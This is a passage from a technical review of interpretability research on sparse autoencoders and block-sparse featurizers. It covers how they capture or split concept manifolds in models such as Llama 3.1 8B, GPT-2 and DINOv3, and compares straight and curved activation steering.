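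Bhalla and colleagues then tested the three regimes on artificial activations. They built 48 manifolds of eight types: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed these at random orientations in 128 dimensions and made each activation by summing points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they selected the atoms that fitted it best, as many as its span has dimensions, and measured how much of the manifold's variance these atoms reconstructed on their own.

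The SAEs shattered the manifolds when few atoms were active, captured them in compact groups when more were active, and diluted them when still more were. The capture score peaked at about four active atoms, which is too few for full capture. Four manifolds together span 10 or 11 dimensions on average, so rebuilding them exactly from compact groups would take about that many active atoms. The test was also easier than a real network in one respect, because all 48 manifolds together span at most 126 dimensions and so fit into the 128-dimensional space without superposition.

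### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues next trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five architectures: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the active atoms across a whole batch of activations) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and they analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To obtain manifolds, they varied one thing in a fixed prompt, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They did the same with ages, colours, weekdays, years and several other concepts.

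On average, none of the architectures captured these manifolds compactly. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's dimension, which Bhalla and colleagues interpret as dilution. Single atoms responded to parts of a manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by Goodfire, the company behind the study, describes a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the temperature manifold and a feature for extreme heat that is active at the other.

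Most SAEs represented years with some atoms for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. This makes the number of atoms harder to interpret. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix includes a circle with a period of 10, so the last digit may well be a concept of its own. The two sets of atoms would then represent two concepts instead of fragments of one. The researchers knew the manifolds in the artificial data because they had built them, but they didn't know the ones in Llama. A large number of atoms there could mean either that one manifold is diluted or that several concepts vary together.

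The number of active atoms may matter too. Most of these SAEs had 64, 128 or 256 active atoms per activation, and in the artificial test, high limits on this number led to dilution. It is still unknown whether a stricter limit would produce capture in Llama.

Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar spread in Mistral 7B. They selected 77 features of the published SAE that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the total activation of all 77. Some spread is unsurprising, however, because the SAE would need twelve features even if each month had its own direction.

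### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many atoms, a researcher can try to find out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions. This can work for a dense tiling, in which each atom closely resembles the next, but it fails on the circle with four atoms, where neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0 and opposite atoms −1. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ignore the directions and look at which atoms are active together.

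They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how magnetic particles influence one another. Let *s_i* be 1 if atom *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive atoms a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *J_ij s_i s_j* + Σ *g_i s_i*)

where the first sum covers all pairs of atoms. The number *g_i* accounts for how often atom *i* is active in general. The coupling *J_ij* is positive if atoms *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other atoms. If the coupling is zero, knowing whether one atom is active reveals nothing more about the other once the rest are known.

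Under capture, the atoms of a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive. Under shattering they exclude each other, so the couplings are negative, and under dilution the signs are mixed. The method searches for groups of atoms with strong couplings of either sign. It then uses PCA to check whether the strengths within each group vary in only a few dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity, using the three best features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, separated the three concepts most clearly, while similarity of directions failed to separate them. The test used only nine features, and it doesn't show that the Ising model improves on the simpler measure. Applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature,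 colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

But strong couplings can arise without a manifold. The model removes indirect links, such as those between two atoms that both accompany a third, but atoms for two separate concepts that often occur together will still have a positive coupling. Negative couplings are hard to estimate for rare atoms. Suppose that a concept is present in 10% of activations and that 32 atoms tile it, with one active at a time. Each atom is active in about 0.3% of activations, and two unrelated atoms this rare would coincide only about once in 100,000 activations. It takes a lot of data to distinguish such a pair from one that never coincides.

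Bhalla and colleagues call the method possible but unreliable, because atoms that respond to several things blur the pattern. Their theory also predicts clear groups under capture and shattering but not under dilution, the regime they found in Llama. Goodfire doubts that grouping features after training is the most efficient approach and is developing new architectures for finding manifolds.

### Can manifolds use up an SAE's atoms?

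Splitting might also prevent an SAE from finding other concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing *N* atoms among concepts. If concept *i* is present in a share *p_i* of activations and receives *n_i* atoms, the SAE minimises

*p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + …, with *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … = *N*

Here *L_i*(*n_i*) is the loss on concept *i* when it is present. The model assumes that each atom is used for one concept and that different concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

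A concept that is simply present or absent needs one atom, and further atoms don't represent it any better. If all concepts were like this, a larger SAE would find more of them, in order of frequency. But for a circle, more atoms keep lowering the loss slightly. With *λ* = 0.1 and a circle that is present in 10% of activations, going from 8 to 24 atoms lowers the average loss by about 0.00045, or 0.00003 per added atom. An atom for a new yes-or-no concept of strength 1 lowers it by about 0.9 times that concept's frequency. Adding an atom to the circle therefore lowers the loss more than adding one for such a concept if the concept occurs less than about once in 30,000 activations.

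To see what happens in large SAEs, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept is proportional to *i*^(−(1+*α*)), and that the loss on each concept is proportional to *n*^(−*β*). If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to *N*. If *β* is smaller, it grows only as

*N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*))

With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many atoms finds only five times as many concepts. A single frequently occurring manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most frequent concept was a manifold with a small *β* and all the others were yes-or-no concepts, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million concepts.

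Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice, because nobody has measured *α* or *β* for the concepts in a real network. They trained SAEs on the surfaces of artificial spheres and found a *β* of about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling as the SAE used more atoms, up to at least 10,000. But when the distance from zero also varied, as it would for a concept that can be more or less intense, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. Engels and colleagues found such variation in real activations, and Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless.

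The encoder probably explains the early levelling-off. The SAEs in these experiments used ReLU or JumpReLU, so each feature was active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a feature is active when an activation extends more than 0.9 along its encoder direction. On a circle of radius 1, the feature covers 26 degrees on either side. At radius 2 it covers 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. Such a feature can't isolate the same narrow arc at every intensity. A TopK feature can, because TopK compares the raw values with each other, and scaling an activation doesn't change their order. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to TopK SAEs.

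The paper's estimate of *α* is less convincing. Michaud and colleagues took two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and ranked each SAE's features by how often they were active. On logarithmic scales, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an *α* between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + *α*), which would make *α* negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime for any positive *β*. In either case, the frequencies are a poor guide to *α* because splitting changes how often features are active.

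Michaud and colleagues also looked for dense tiling directly. If 26 or more atoms tile a circle evenly, neighbouring atoms have cosine similarities above 0.97. Some Gemma Scope SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour that close. They examined one of these SAEs further, with 262,000 features, and found that those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. An SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1 had a larger share of close pairs, but these might be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty hardly discourages. So there is little sign of densely tiled circles in Gemma, though a manifold with more dimensions could still take up many atoms without any two being so similar.

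### Does geometry explain unstable features and unreliable steering?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain several known failures of SAEs, including the instability of features between training runs. Many sets of atoms can cover a manifold equally well, so different runs can learn different sets. On a circle, this effect is small. Rotating the four-atom solution by any angle leaves the reconstruction exact. If two runs find solutions at random angles, their matched atoms have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.71. With 32 atoms, the similarity is always above 0.99. Circles alone therefore can't explain the average of 0.54 that Fel and colleagues measured on DINOv2. Subspaces with many dimensions might explain it, because two bases of such a subspace can differ much more.

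Bhalla and colleagues offer some evidence for their explanation. When they compared different SAEs trained on Llama, the atoms matched poorly, but the SAEs responded very similarly to inputs from a given manifold, as one would expect if different atoms cover the same shape. However, they compared different architectures and settings, not repeated runs of one SAE. Some agreement is also inevitable, because any two SAEs that reconstruct a manifold accurately must preserve the distances between its points.

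Splitting can also happen when every concept is a direction. Suppose that "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1 when the word is "lion". An SAE can represent the word with two atoms, for a total strength of 2, or with a single atom halfway between them at strength 1.41, as with the diagonal atom on the circle. The single atom is sparser because it uses fewer atoms and less total strength, but the feature for "starts with L" is then inactive on "lion". This is called feature absorption, where a concept's main features are weak or inactive because other features represent it. Any two concepts that often occur together can produce a merged atom, so a concept being spread over several features is not in itself evidence of a manifold.

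Dalili and Mahdavi partly tested the two explanations with an SAE whose units are small subspaces instead of directions. On GPT-2, they measured how often all the main features for a word's first letter were inactive while another feature carried much of the information. With 120 active coordinates, this happened in 8.7% of cases for the subspace SAE and 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. With 60, the best ordinary SAE did slightly better, at 14.8% against 16.3%. A mismatch between directions and subspaces may therefore cause some absorption, but much of it remains when the features are subspaces. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because switching coordinates on in groups reduces the number of separate units that can be active.

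The evidence on steering is similarly ambiguous. If the weekdays lie on a circle, adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's activation gives a result that points halfway between the two days but is 1.8 times as far from zero as either, so it is off the circle. If the days instead had seven perpendicular directions, the result would contain both Monday and Tuesday, so it wouldn't be an ordinary Tuesday either. Absorption could also make steering fail, because suppressing the "starts with L" feature has no effect on a word where that feature is already inactive.

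Bhalla and colleagues changed Llama's activations by moving them between the averages for neighbouring values of a concept. They did not steer with single features. If geometry is the main cause of these failures, features for curved concepts should be less stable and worse for steering than features for one-dimensional concepts in the same SAE, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

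## Do methods built on subspaces recover concepts better?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) switches each atom on or off separately, so it can spread a concept with several dimensions over many features. A featurizer is any method that splits activations into features. A block-sparse featurizer groups the atoms into blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole, so its unit is a subspace, as in MCD. But it can add several subspaces together in one activation, and the subspaces can overlap, so their dimensions can add up to more than the number of neurons. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues proposed these featurizers for activations that are additive mixtures of manifolds, taking the principle from older statistical work on group sparsity.

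### Selecting blocks by their length

If each block *g* has *b* atoms, the encoder computes *b* coordinates for it. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the set *S* of active blocks:

*ĥ* = Σ_(*g* ∈ *S*) (*z_g*₁*w_g*₁ + … + *z_gb* *w_gb*)

The featurizer selects blocks by the length of their coordinates, ‖*z_g*‖ = √(*z_g*₁² + … + *z_gb*²). Coordinates can be negative, so two atoms are enough for the circle of weekdays. There are three variants:

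- **Vanilla** keeps the *k* blocks with the greatest length and learns the encoder and decoder independently.
- **Grassmannian** also keeps the *k* longest, but the atoms within a block must be perpendicular and of length one. The encoder reuses the decoder's atoms, apart from one scale factor.
- **Group Lasso** has no fixed *k*. It shortens every block by a threshold *θ*, removes blocks shorter than *θ*, and adds a penalty on the sum of the lengths.

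Suppose there are three blocks of two atoms each. The last row of the table shows a TopK SAE with the same six raw values and two active features.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 3, −4 | 4.5, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Length | 5 | 4.5 | 1.41 |
| Vanilla or Grassmannian, *k* = 1 | 3, −4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Group Lasso, *θ* = 2 | 1.8, −2.4 | 2.5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| TopK SAE, two active | 3, 0 | 4.5, 0 | 0, 0 |

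The Vanilla and Grassmannian variants keep both coordinates of block 1, while the SAE keeps one coordinate from each of two blocks and loses the −4. Like the L1 penalty, Group Lasso has the drawback of shrinking what it keeps, and here it reduces the length of block 1 from 5 to 3.

All three variants approximate the same ideal loss, which is too hard to minimise exactly for a large dictionary:

½‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (number of active blocks)

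Fel and colleagues derived this loss from an assumption about how activations arise. Each concept is present with probability *π*, independently of the others. When it is present, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume *V*. Random noise with variance *σ*² is then added to the sum. The most probable code for an activation is the one that minimises the loss above, with

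*λ* = *σ*² log(*V*(1 − *π*)/*π*)

The rarer a concept is, the more its block has to improve the reconstruction to be worth activating. Within an active block, the penalty is the same at every position, because all positions are assumed to be equally likely.

The penalty also does not depend on the choice of basis within a block. If a block's coordinates are (3, 4), rotating its atoms can turn them into (5, 0) without changing the reconstruction. The length stays at 5, but the sum of absolute values falls from 7 to 5. This is why an L1 penalty favors extra atoms in the same plane, while a block-sparse featurizer's penalty does not.

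As a result, a single coordinate has no meaning on its own. Fel and colleagues instead use a block's length to measure how strongly the concept is present, and run PCA on the block's contributions to see how the concept varies. The PCA matters because a block identifies only the plane that contains the weekdays, and a researcher still has to find the circle in it.

### Tests with known concepts

To check whether blocks recover the right concepts, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations in 128 dimensions by summing points from four shapes at a time, much as Bhalla and colleagues had done. They used 128 shapes, half of them line segments. Together the 128 shapes span about 237 dimensions, more than the activations have, so this test includes superposition.

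For each concept, they found the block whose activity best predicted the concept's presence and measured how much of the concept's variance this block alone reconstructed (*R*²). The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A reconstruction using the true subspaces in each activation reached 0.99. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, although it could use as many atoms per concept as the concept's span has dimensions.

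This is a clear advantage, but the data was made to fit the method's assumptions. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings. For the Vanilla variant, these included four active blocks, which matches the number of concepts in each activation, but nobody knows that number for a real network.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian variant independently. They also used 128 concepts with four in each activation, but their shapes and settings differed, so the scores of the two studies are not comparable. Their featurizer had 256 blocks of three atoms, four of them active. The SAE had the same number of parameters and of active coordinates. They also tried two ways of grouping the SAE's atoms after training, based on when the atoms are active. These are the average *R*² scores:

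| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When concepts occurred independently, grouping closed about 70% of the gap between the SAE and the blocks. Much of the gap therefore came from the SAE splitting concepts across atoms rather than missing them. When certain concepts tended to occur together, grouping worked less well because atoms of different concepts were active at the same time, but the blocks were unaffected.

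### Blocks that split or merge concepts

The average of 0.77 is still well below a perfect score. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the featurizer ten times with different random seeds and counted how many blocks each concept needed to reach an *R*² of 0.8. One block was almost always enough for segments, spheres, helices and tori. Other shapes needed one block in some runs and two in others, and sometimes eight were too few. Every concept fitted into one block in at least one run.

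Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not stop the splitting. Allowing more active blocks made it worse. With eight active blocks for four concepts, no concept fitted into a single block. This could be a serious problem in practice, because the number of concepts in a real activation probably varies.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that split a concept between them. The blocks in each pair began to specialise in the concept at about the same time, then moved apart until they covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. A possible cause is that each block learns only from activations in which it is active, which reinforces any difference between them. But perpendicular parts reconstruct a concept best when both blocks are active, and the limit on active blocks discourages that. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why the splits form.

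They propose a different selection rule, Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with a block already accepted. Each accepted block gets a win. If the overlap between two blocks exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever they compete. The rule starts after about 16 passes through the data, so that blocks can specialise first.

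On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. (The average *R*² in the table is also 0.77, but it is a different measure.) This is a large improvement, but Jerpelea and Ananthram were testing their own method, and only on artificial data. In a real network, the subspaces of two different concepts may overlap, and the rule could then treat them as competing.

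Blocks can also merge concepts. In the same tests, one three-dimensional block sometimes represented up to three separate line segments. To prevent this, Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, hoping each concept would settle in a block of the right size. All four selection rules they tried failed. For example, selecting by length favoured the three-dimensional blocks, while dividing the length by the square root of the block's dimension favoured the one-dimensional ones. The right assignment would have had a lower loss, but training didn't reach it. Moving a concept from one block to another raises the loss for a while.

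They briefly report that splitting also occurs in real image models. In DINOv3 and CLIP, most of the concepts they examined were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### Description length

For a real network, nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare with the blocks. Reconstruction error can't replace it, because larger blocks always lower the error. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, meaning the number of bits it takes to transmit an activation to within a fixed error. With *G* blocks, of which *k* are active, the total is

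log₂(*G* choose *k*) + bits for the coordinates + bits for the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active. With 4,096 blocks of three atoms and eight active blocks, it is 81 bits. An SAE with the same 12,288 atoms and 24 active ones would need 247 bits, because it has to specify each active atom separately. Larger blocks leave less error to transmit but require more coordinates, so the best size balances the two.

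Fel and colleagues set the permitted error at 20% of the variance. They had found that errors up to that level hardly affected image classification and segmentation from DINOv3's activations, although depth estimation needed an error below about 10%. At 20%, the Grassmannian variant gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. It needed fewer bits than single directions for every number of blocks and active blocks they tried.

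The result for the Vanilla variant was less clear. Its best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Fel and colleagues warn that the differences near the best size are small and that only the general advantage of blocks is reliable. Even that advantage depends partly on their setup, which varied the block size but kept the number of blocks fixed. A featurizer with blocks of three therefore had three times as many atoms and active coordinates as the SAE. The description length accounts for these extras, but a comparison with an SAE of equal size would be more direct.

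### How many dimensions does a concept have?

A block may use only some of its dimensions. Fel and colleagues used the stable rank to measure how many, which divides the total variation within a block by the variation along its strongest direction. It is 1 if a block's activations vary along a single line and 2 if they vary equally in two directions. On DINOv3, the average stayed between two and four even when blocks had 16 dimensions. They conclude that the model's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

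That number depends heavily on the measure. The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, while the effective rank, which Fel and colleagues also report, gives them more. For blocks of 16 dimensions, the effective rank was about 60 to 66% of the block size (roughly ten dimensions) in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants, but only 17% (fewer than three) in the Group Lasso variant.

Merging makes the estimate harder to interpret, because a block that combines three unrelated one-dimensional concepts can also have a rank of three. Rank alone can't distinguish such blocks from irreducible ones, but the separability and mixture indices that Engels and colleagues introduced could help. The evidence therefore supports the claim that blocks in DINOv3 use more than one dimension, but not yet the claim that the model's concepts typically have two to four dimensions.

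### Curves and light in image models

The image classifier InceptionV1 has a well-known family of neurons that detect curves, each within a narrow range of orientations. Earlier work with SAEs had found more such detectors, which filled gaps between the neurons. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 dimensions and found a single block that is active for curves of every orientation. As the orientation *θ* goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed path, which they split into harmonics:

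*m*(*θ*) = Σ_*ω* (*p_ω* cos(*ωθ*) + *q_ω* sin(*ωθ*))

The vectors *p_ω* and *q_ω* span a plane in which the path circles *ω* times. The first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic has the same value for curves that differ by 180 degrees, which may explain why some of the neurons respond to both.

A concept's intrinsic dimension, span and stable rank differ in this example. Orientation has an intrinsic dimension of one because it needs one coordinate, while its first three harmonics span six dimensions. The stable rank is at most 3.4 because the strongest direction holds at least half of the first harmonic's 59%.

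To check that the higher harmonics were real, Fel and colleagues replaced everything except the first harmonic with random noise of equal strength. The second and third harmonics fell to 0.04% each. This rules out noise as their source, but they are less surprising than the comparison makes them seem. Karkada and colleagues' analysis of months implies that a ring has higher harmonics whenever the similarity of two points depends only on the angle between them and isn't an exact cosine. Fel and colleagues' result is good evidence that one block can keep together a family that an SAE splits, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because they knew which family to look for.

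They also searched DINOv3 for concepts related to light, using images of twelve computer-generated objects under a moving sun. Whatever the object was, the length of one block varied with the amount of sunlight on it, and another block varied with the amount of shadow. The strength of a single direction could also vary with sunlight, so this example is weaker evidence that the concept needs a block.

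In a broader comparison on DINOv3, the best block for an ImageNet class detected that class better than the best SAE feature did. But the test used labels to fit a separate direction within each block for each class. An SAE feature has only one direction, so the blocks had an advantage.

### Subspaces in language models

Fel and colleagues tested their method only on vision models in this paper, and they suspect that blocks would not suit language as well. Dalili and Mahdavi nevertheless obtained some good results in language models with a similar method, the subspace-aware SAE (SASA). It also selects blocks by length but adds a penalty on the number of dimensions they use:

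‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(‖*D*₁*E*₁‖_* + ‖*D*₂*E*₂‖_* + …)

*E_g* and *D_g* are the parts of the encoder and decoder that belong to block *g*. Their product maps an activation to the block's contribution. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly it passes on each direction. The penalty pushes small singular values towards zero, so a block can end up with fewer dimensions than it has atoms.

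On artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks for eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9. It therefore shrinks the blocks that are too large, but still uses about four dimensions for a one-dimensional concept.

Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that the best solution uses one block for one concept, and that this block spans the concept's subspace. The proof assumes a fairly weak penalty and activations that contain a single concept, spread evenly over a sphere. It doesn't cover activations that sum several concepts, where Jerpelea and Ananthram found splitting with a different block method.

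Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three types of SAE on GPT-2. All were trained on the same data and had 24,576 atoms and about 120 active coordinates. SASA's atoms were in 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active.

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-2's performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
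| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score of automated explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The first row uses the lenient scale, on which setting all activations to zero counts as 0%. The performance loss is small in both cases but about four times as large for SASA.

The second and third rows use ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. In the prediction test, a classifier had to identify, for example, which weekday a text mentioned, using either one block of six coordinates or up to six SAE features. SASA did much better in both tests, which is the best evidence so far that blocks keep related values together in a language model. But the prediction test selected features by how well they detected the whole family. A feature active only for Tuesday is a poor detector of weekdays in general, even though it would help identify the day.

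Automated explanations fitted SASA's blocks less well, perhaps because one sentence can't easily describe several related values. One block in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block's subspace. This could be a single concept of calendar time or several concepts merged into one block.

In Mistral 7B, eight SASA blocks responded to names of months, and two of them supplied 67% of the eight blocks' activity, compared with 28% for the published SAE's twelve main features. The two blocks contain 16 atoms, so SASA doesn't use fewer atoms here, but a person has far fewer units to inspect. Dalili and Mahdavi ran all these tests of SASA themselves.

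### Three other units

Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers to describe activations in language models. The method assumes that each activation comes from one component *c*:

*h* = *μ_c* + *W_c* *z* + noise

Here *μ_c* is the component's centre and *W_c* contains a few directions around it. The unit is therefore a local region that doesn't have to include the origin. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, the mixture could use twelve components, one for each month, but each would need its own copy of the weekday circle.

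Fel and colleagues tested this method on their artificial data, where it scored an *R*² of 0.38. The score rose to 0.88 when they used the same directions but added several components together, so the components had learned useful subspaces. The low score is mainly due to the test data, in which every activation contains four concepts. It is weak evidence against the method, especially since it comes from researchers with a competing method.

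They also tested Francel's SMixAE (2026), another method for language models. Its many small encoders, called experts, each reduce the activation to a few coordinates, and the decoder uses the experts with the longest outputs. SMixAE scored 0.71, or 0.85 after Fel and colleagues changed its encoder to allow negative values without distortion and selected experts separately for each activation. Francel had already reported that SMixAE did poorly on data of this kind.

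Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, use features that are quadratic functions of the activation *h*, built from products such as (*u* · *h*)(*v* · *h*). Quadratic functions can describe curved sets. For example, if *u* and *v* span the plane of the weekdays, the equation (*u* · *h*)² + (*v* · *h*)² = 1 holds on the circle but not at its centre, while a block includes both. Neither Fel and colleagues nor Jerpelea and Ananthram compared this approach with blocks.

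### Object labels and robot models

If blocks don't keep concepts together by themselves, labels might help. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) trains Vanilla featurizers on DINOv3 using the outlines of labelled objects. It initializes one block for each type of object with the strongest directions in patches that show it. During training, it rewards a chosen block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings, and for being active on the object and inactive elsewhere.

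With 4,096 blocks, the chosen block reconstructed 42.8% of this difference on average, compared with 21.4% without guidance. More than half of the information about an object therefore still lay outside its block. The share of variance that the whole featurizer explained fell from 80.4% without guidance to 76.9% with it.

Chang and Krutsylo also trained versions with only 75 blocks and checked whether the image regions that most strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. They did in 93.4% of pairs with guidance and 59.9% without. Language models, not people, made these judgements. The comparison did not include an ordinary SAE, so it shows the benefit of labels more than that of blocks. Guidance also helped with types of object that the researchers had excluded from it. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the best single block detected 66% of image crops containing such an object,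 compared with 57% without guidance. For the labelled objects, however, the method no longer discovers concepts, because people have chosen them in advance.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with SAEs, both trained on about 52 million activations from MolmoAct2, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In one comparison, 21 active blocks of three atoms had about the same number of active coordinates as an SAE with 63 active features. In the middle and later layers, the best single block predicted quantities such as the position of the robot's hand better than the best single SAE feature did. Removing a block also changed the robot's predicted movement more than removing a feature did. Both results are easier to achieve with three coordinates than with one. For blocks of 16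 dimensions, the average stable rank was about 5.3, higher than on DINOv3.

The same study measured how many features it takes to redirect the robot's arm towards a different object. Changing the representation of the camera image took 20.4 blocks on average and achieved 84.6% of the effect of replacing whole activations. With the SAE, it took 36.3 features and achieved 97.3%. The block count is lower only because each block contains several coordinates but counts as one feature. The intervention used about 61 coordinates with blocks and 36 with the SAE.

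## Which account predicts what happens when activations are changed?

A shape in a plot of activations may have nothing to do with how the network computes its answers. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle but fails at calendar arithmetic, and word statistics alone can produce such circles. To test whether a shape affects the output, researchers change an activation while the network runs, let the later layers continue from the changed value, and compare the output with what the proposed shape predicts. Steering usually means adding a multiple of one vector, such as the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, which moves the activation along a straight line.

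### A straight line and an arc

Suppose a network represents the months as twelve points on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre, (0, 0), which represents no month. The midpoint of the arc that follows the calendar from January to July is April. If each month instead had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, the midpoint of the straight line would be half the January vector plus half the July vector.

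If a later layer reads each month by taking a dot product with that month's vector, the halfway points give these readings:

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, arc | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate directions, straight line | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On the circle, January has the highest reading until the straight path reaches the centre, and July has the highest reading after that, so April never does. Both accounts therefore predict a jump from January to July, but they differ at the midpoint. All twelve months should be equally likely there if they lie on a circle, whereas January and July should be more likely than the rest if the months have separate directions.

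### Steering along a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the layer 28 activations of all questions with that answer, and they fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. For every pair of answers, they then moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, either straight or along the curve. At each step they measured how far the output probabilities *p* were from the nearest point *q* on the output curve:

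distance = −log(√(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + …)

The researchers also tested the reverse. They started from a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely these activations followed the fitted activation curve, using an *R*² where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Distance, straight path | Distance, curved path | *R*², straight path | *R*², path found from outputs |
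|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, the curved paths stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than the straight ones. (The paper defines the score as an average distance along the path, but a score of 5.21 would then mean almost no overlap with any natural output. The scores are more likely sums over the steps, so they are only safe to compare within a task.) Along the curve, probability passed from each value to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. These results fit the idea that the region inside the curve is empty better than the idea that it represents blends of two answers.

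Much of the first result follows from the design, though. The curve passes through the average activation for every answer, and a model that receives the average activation for Wednesday will probably answer "Wednesday" whatever shape the averages form. The reverse test is more informative because it optimises only for the outputs. But the search was limited to 32 principal components of the same activations, and the *R*² doesn't count deviations in directions the fitted curve doesn't extend in.

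Layer 28 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds months as ordinary numbers and only forms a circle of months in its later layers. The steering results therefore show how the model represents an answer it has nearly finished computing, but not that it uses the circle to compute that answer.

Another experiment in the same study rules out word statistics in the training data as the explanation of the match. The researchers assigned arbitrary tokens to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over them, so it could learn which tokens were neighbours only from the prompt. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the predicted row but not the column, while straight-line steering again caused jumps.

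The researchers also trained a small network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. Moving the activations along a curve to change the car's position produced frames in which the car moved smoothly uphill. Moving them along a straight line produced blurred cars and then a sudden jump. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, these outputs were probabilities that the researchers computed from the activations' distances to the average activation for each position. This made a high correlation almost inevitable, so the frames are better evidence.

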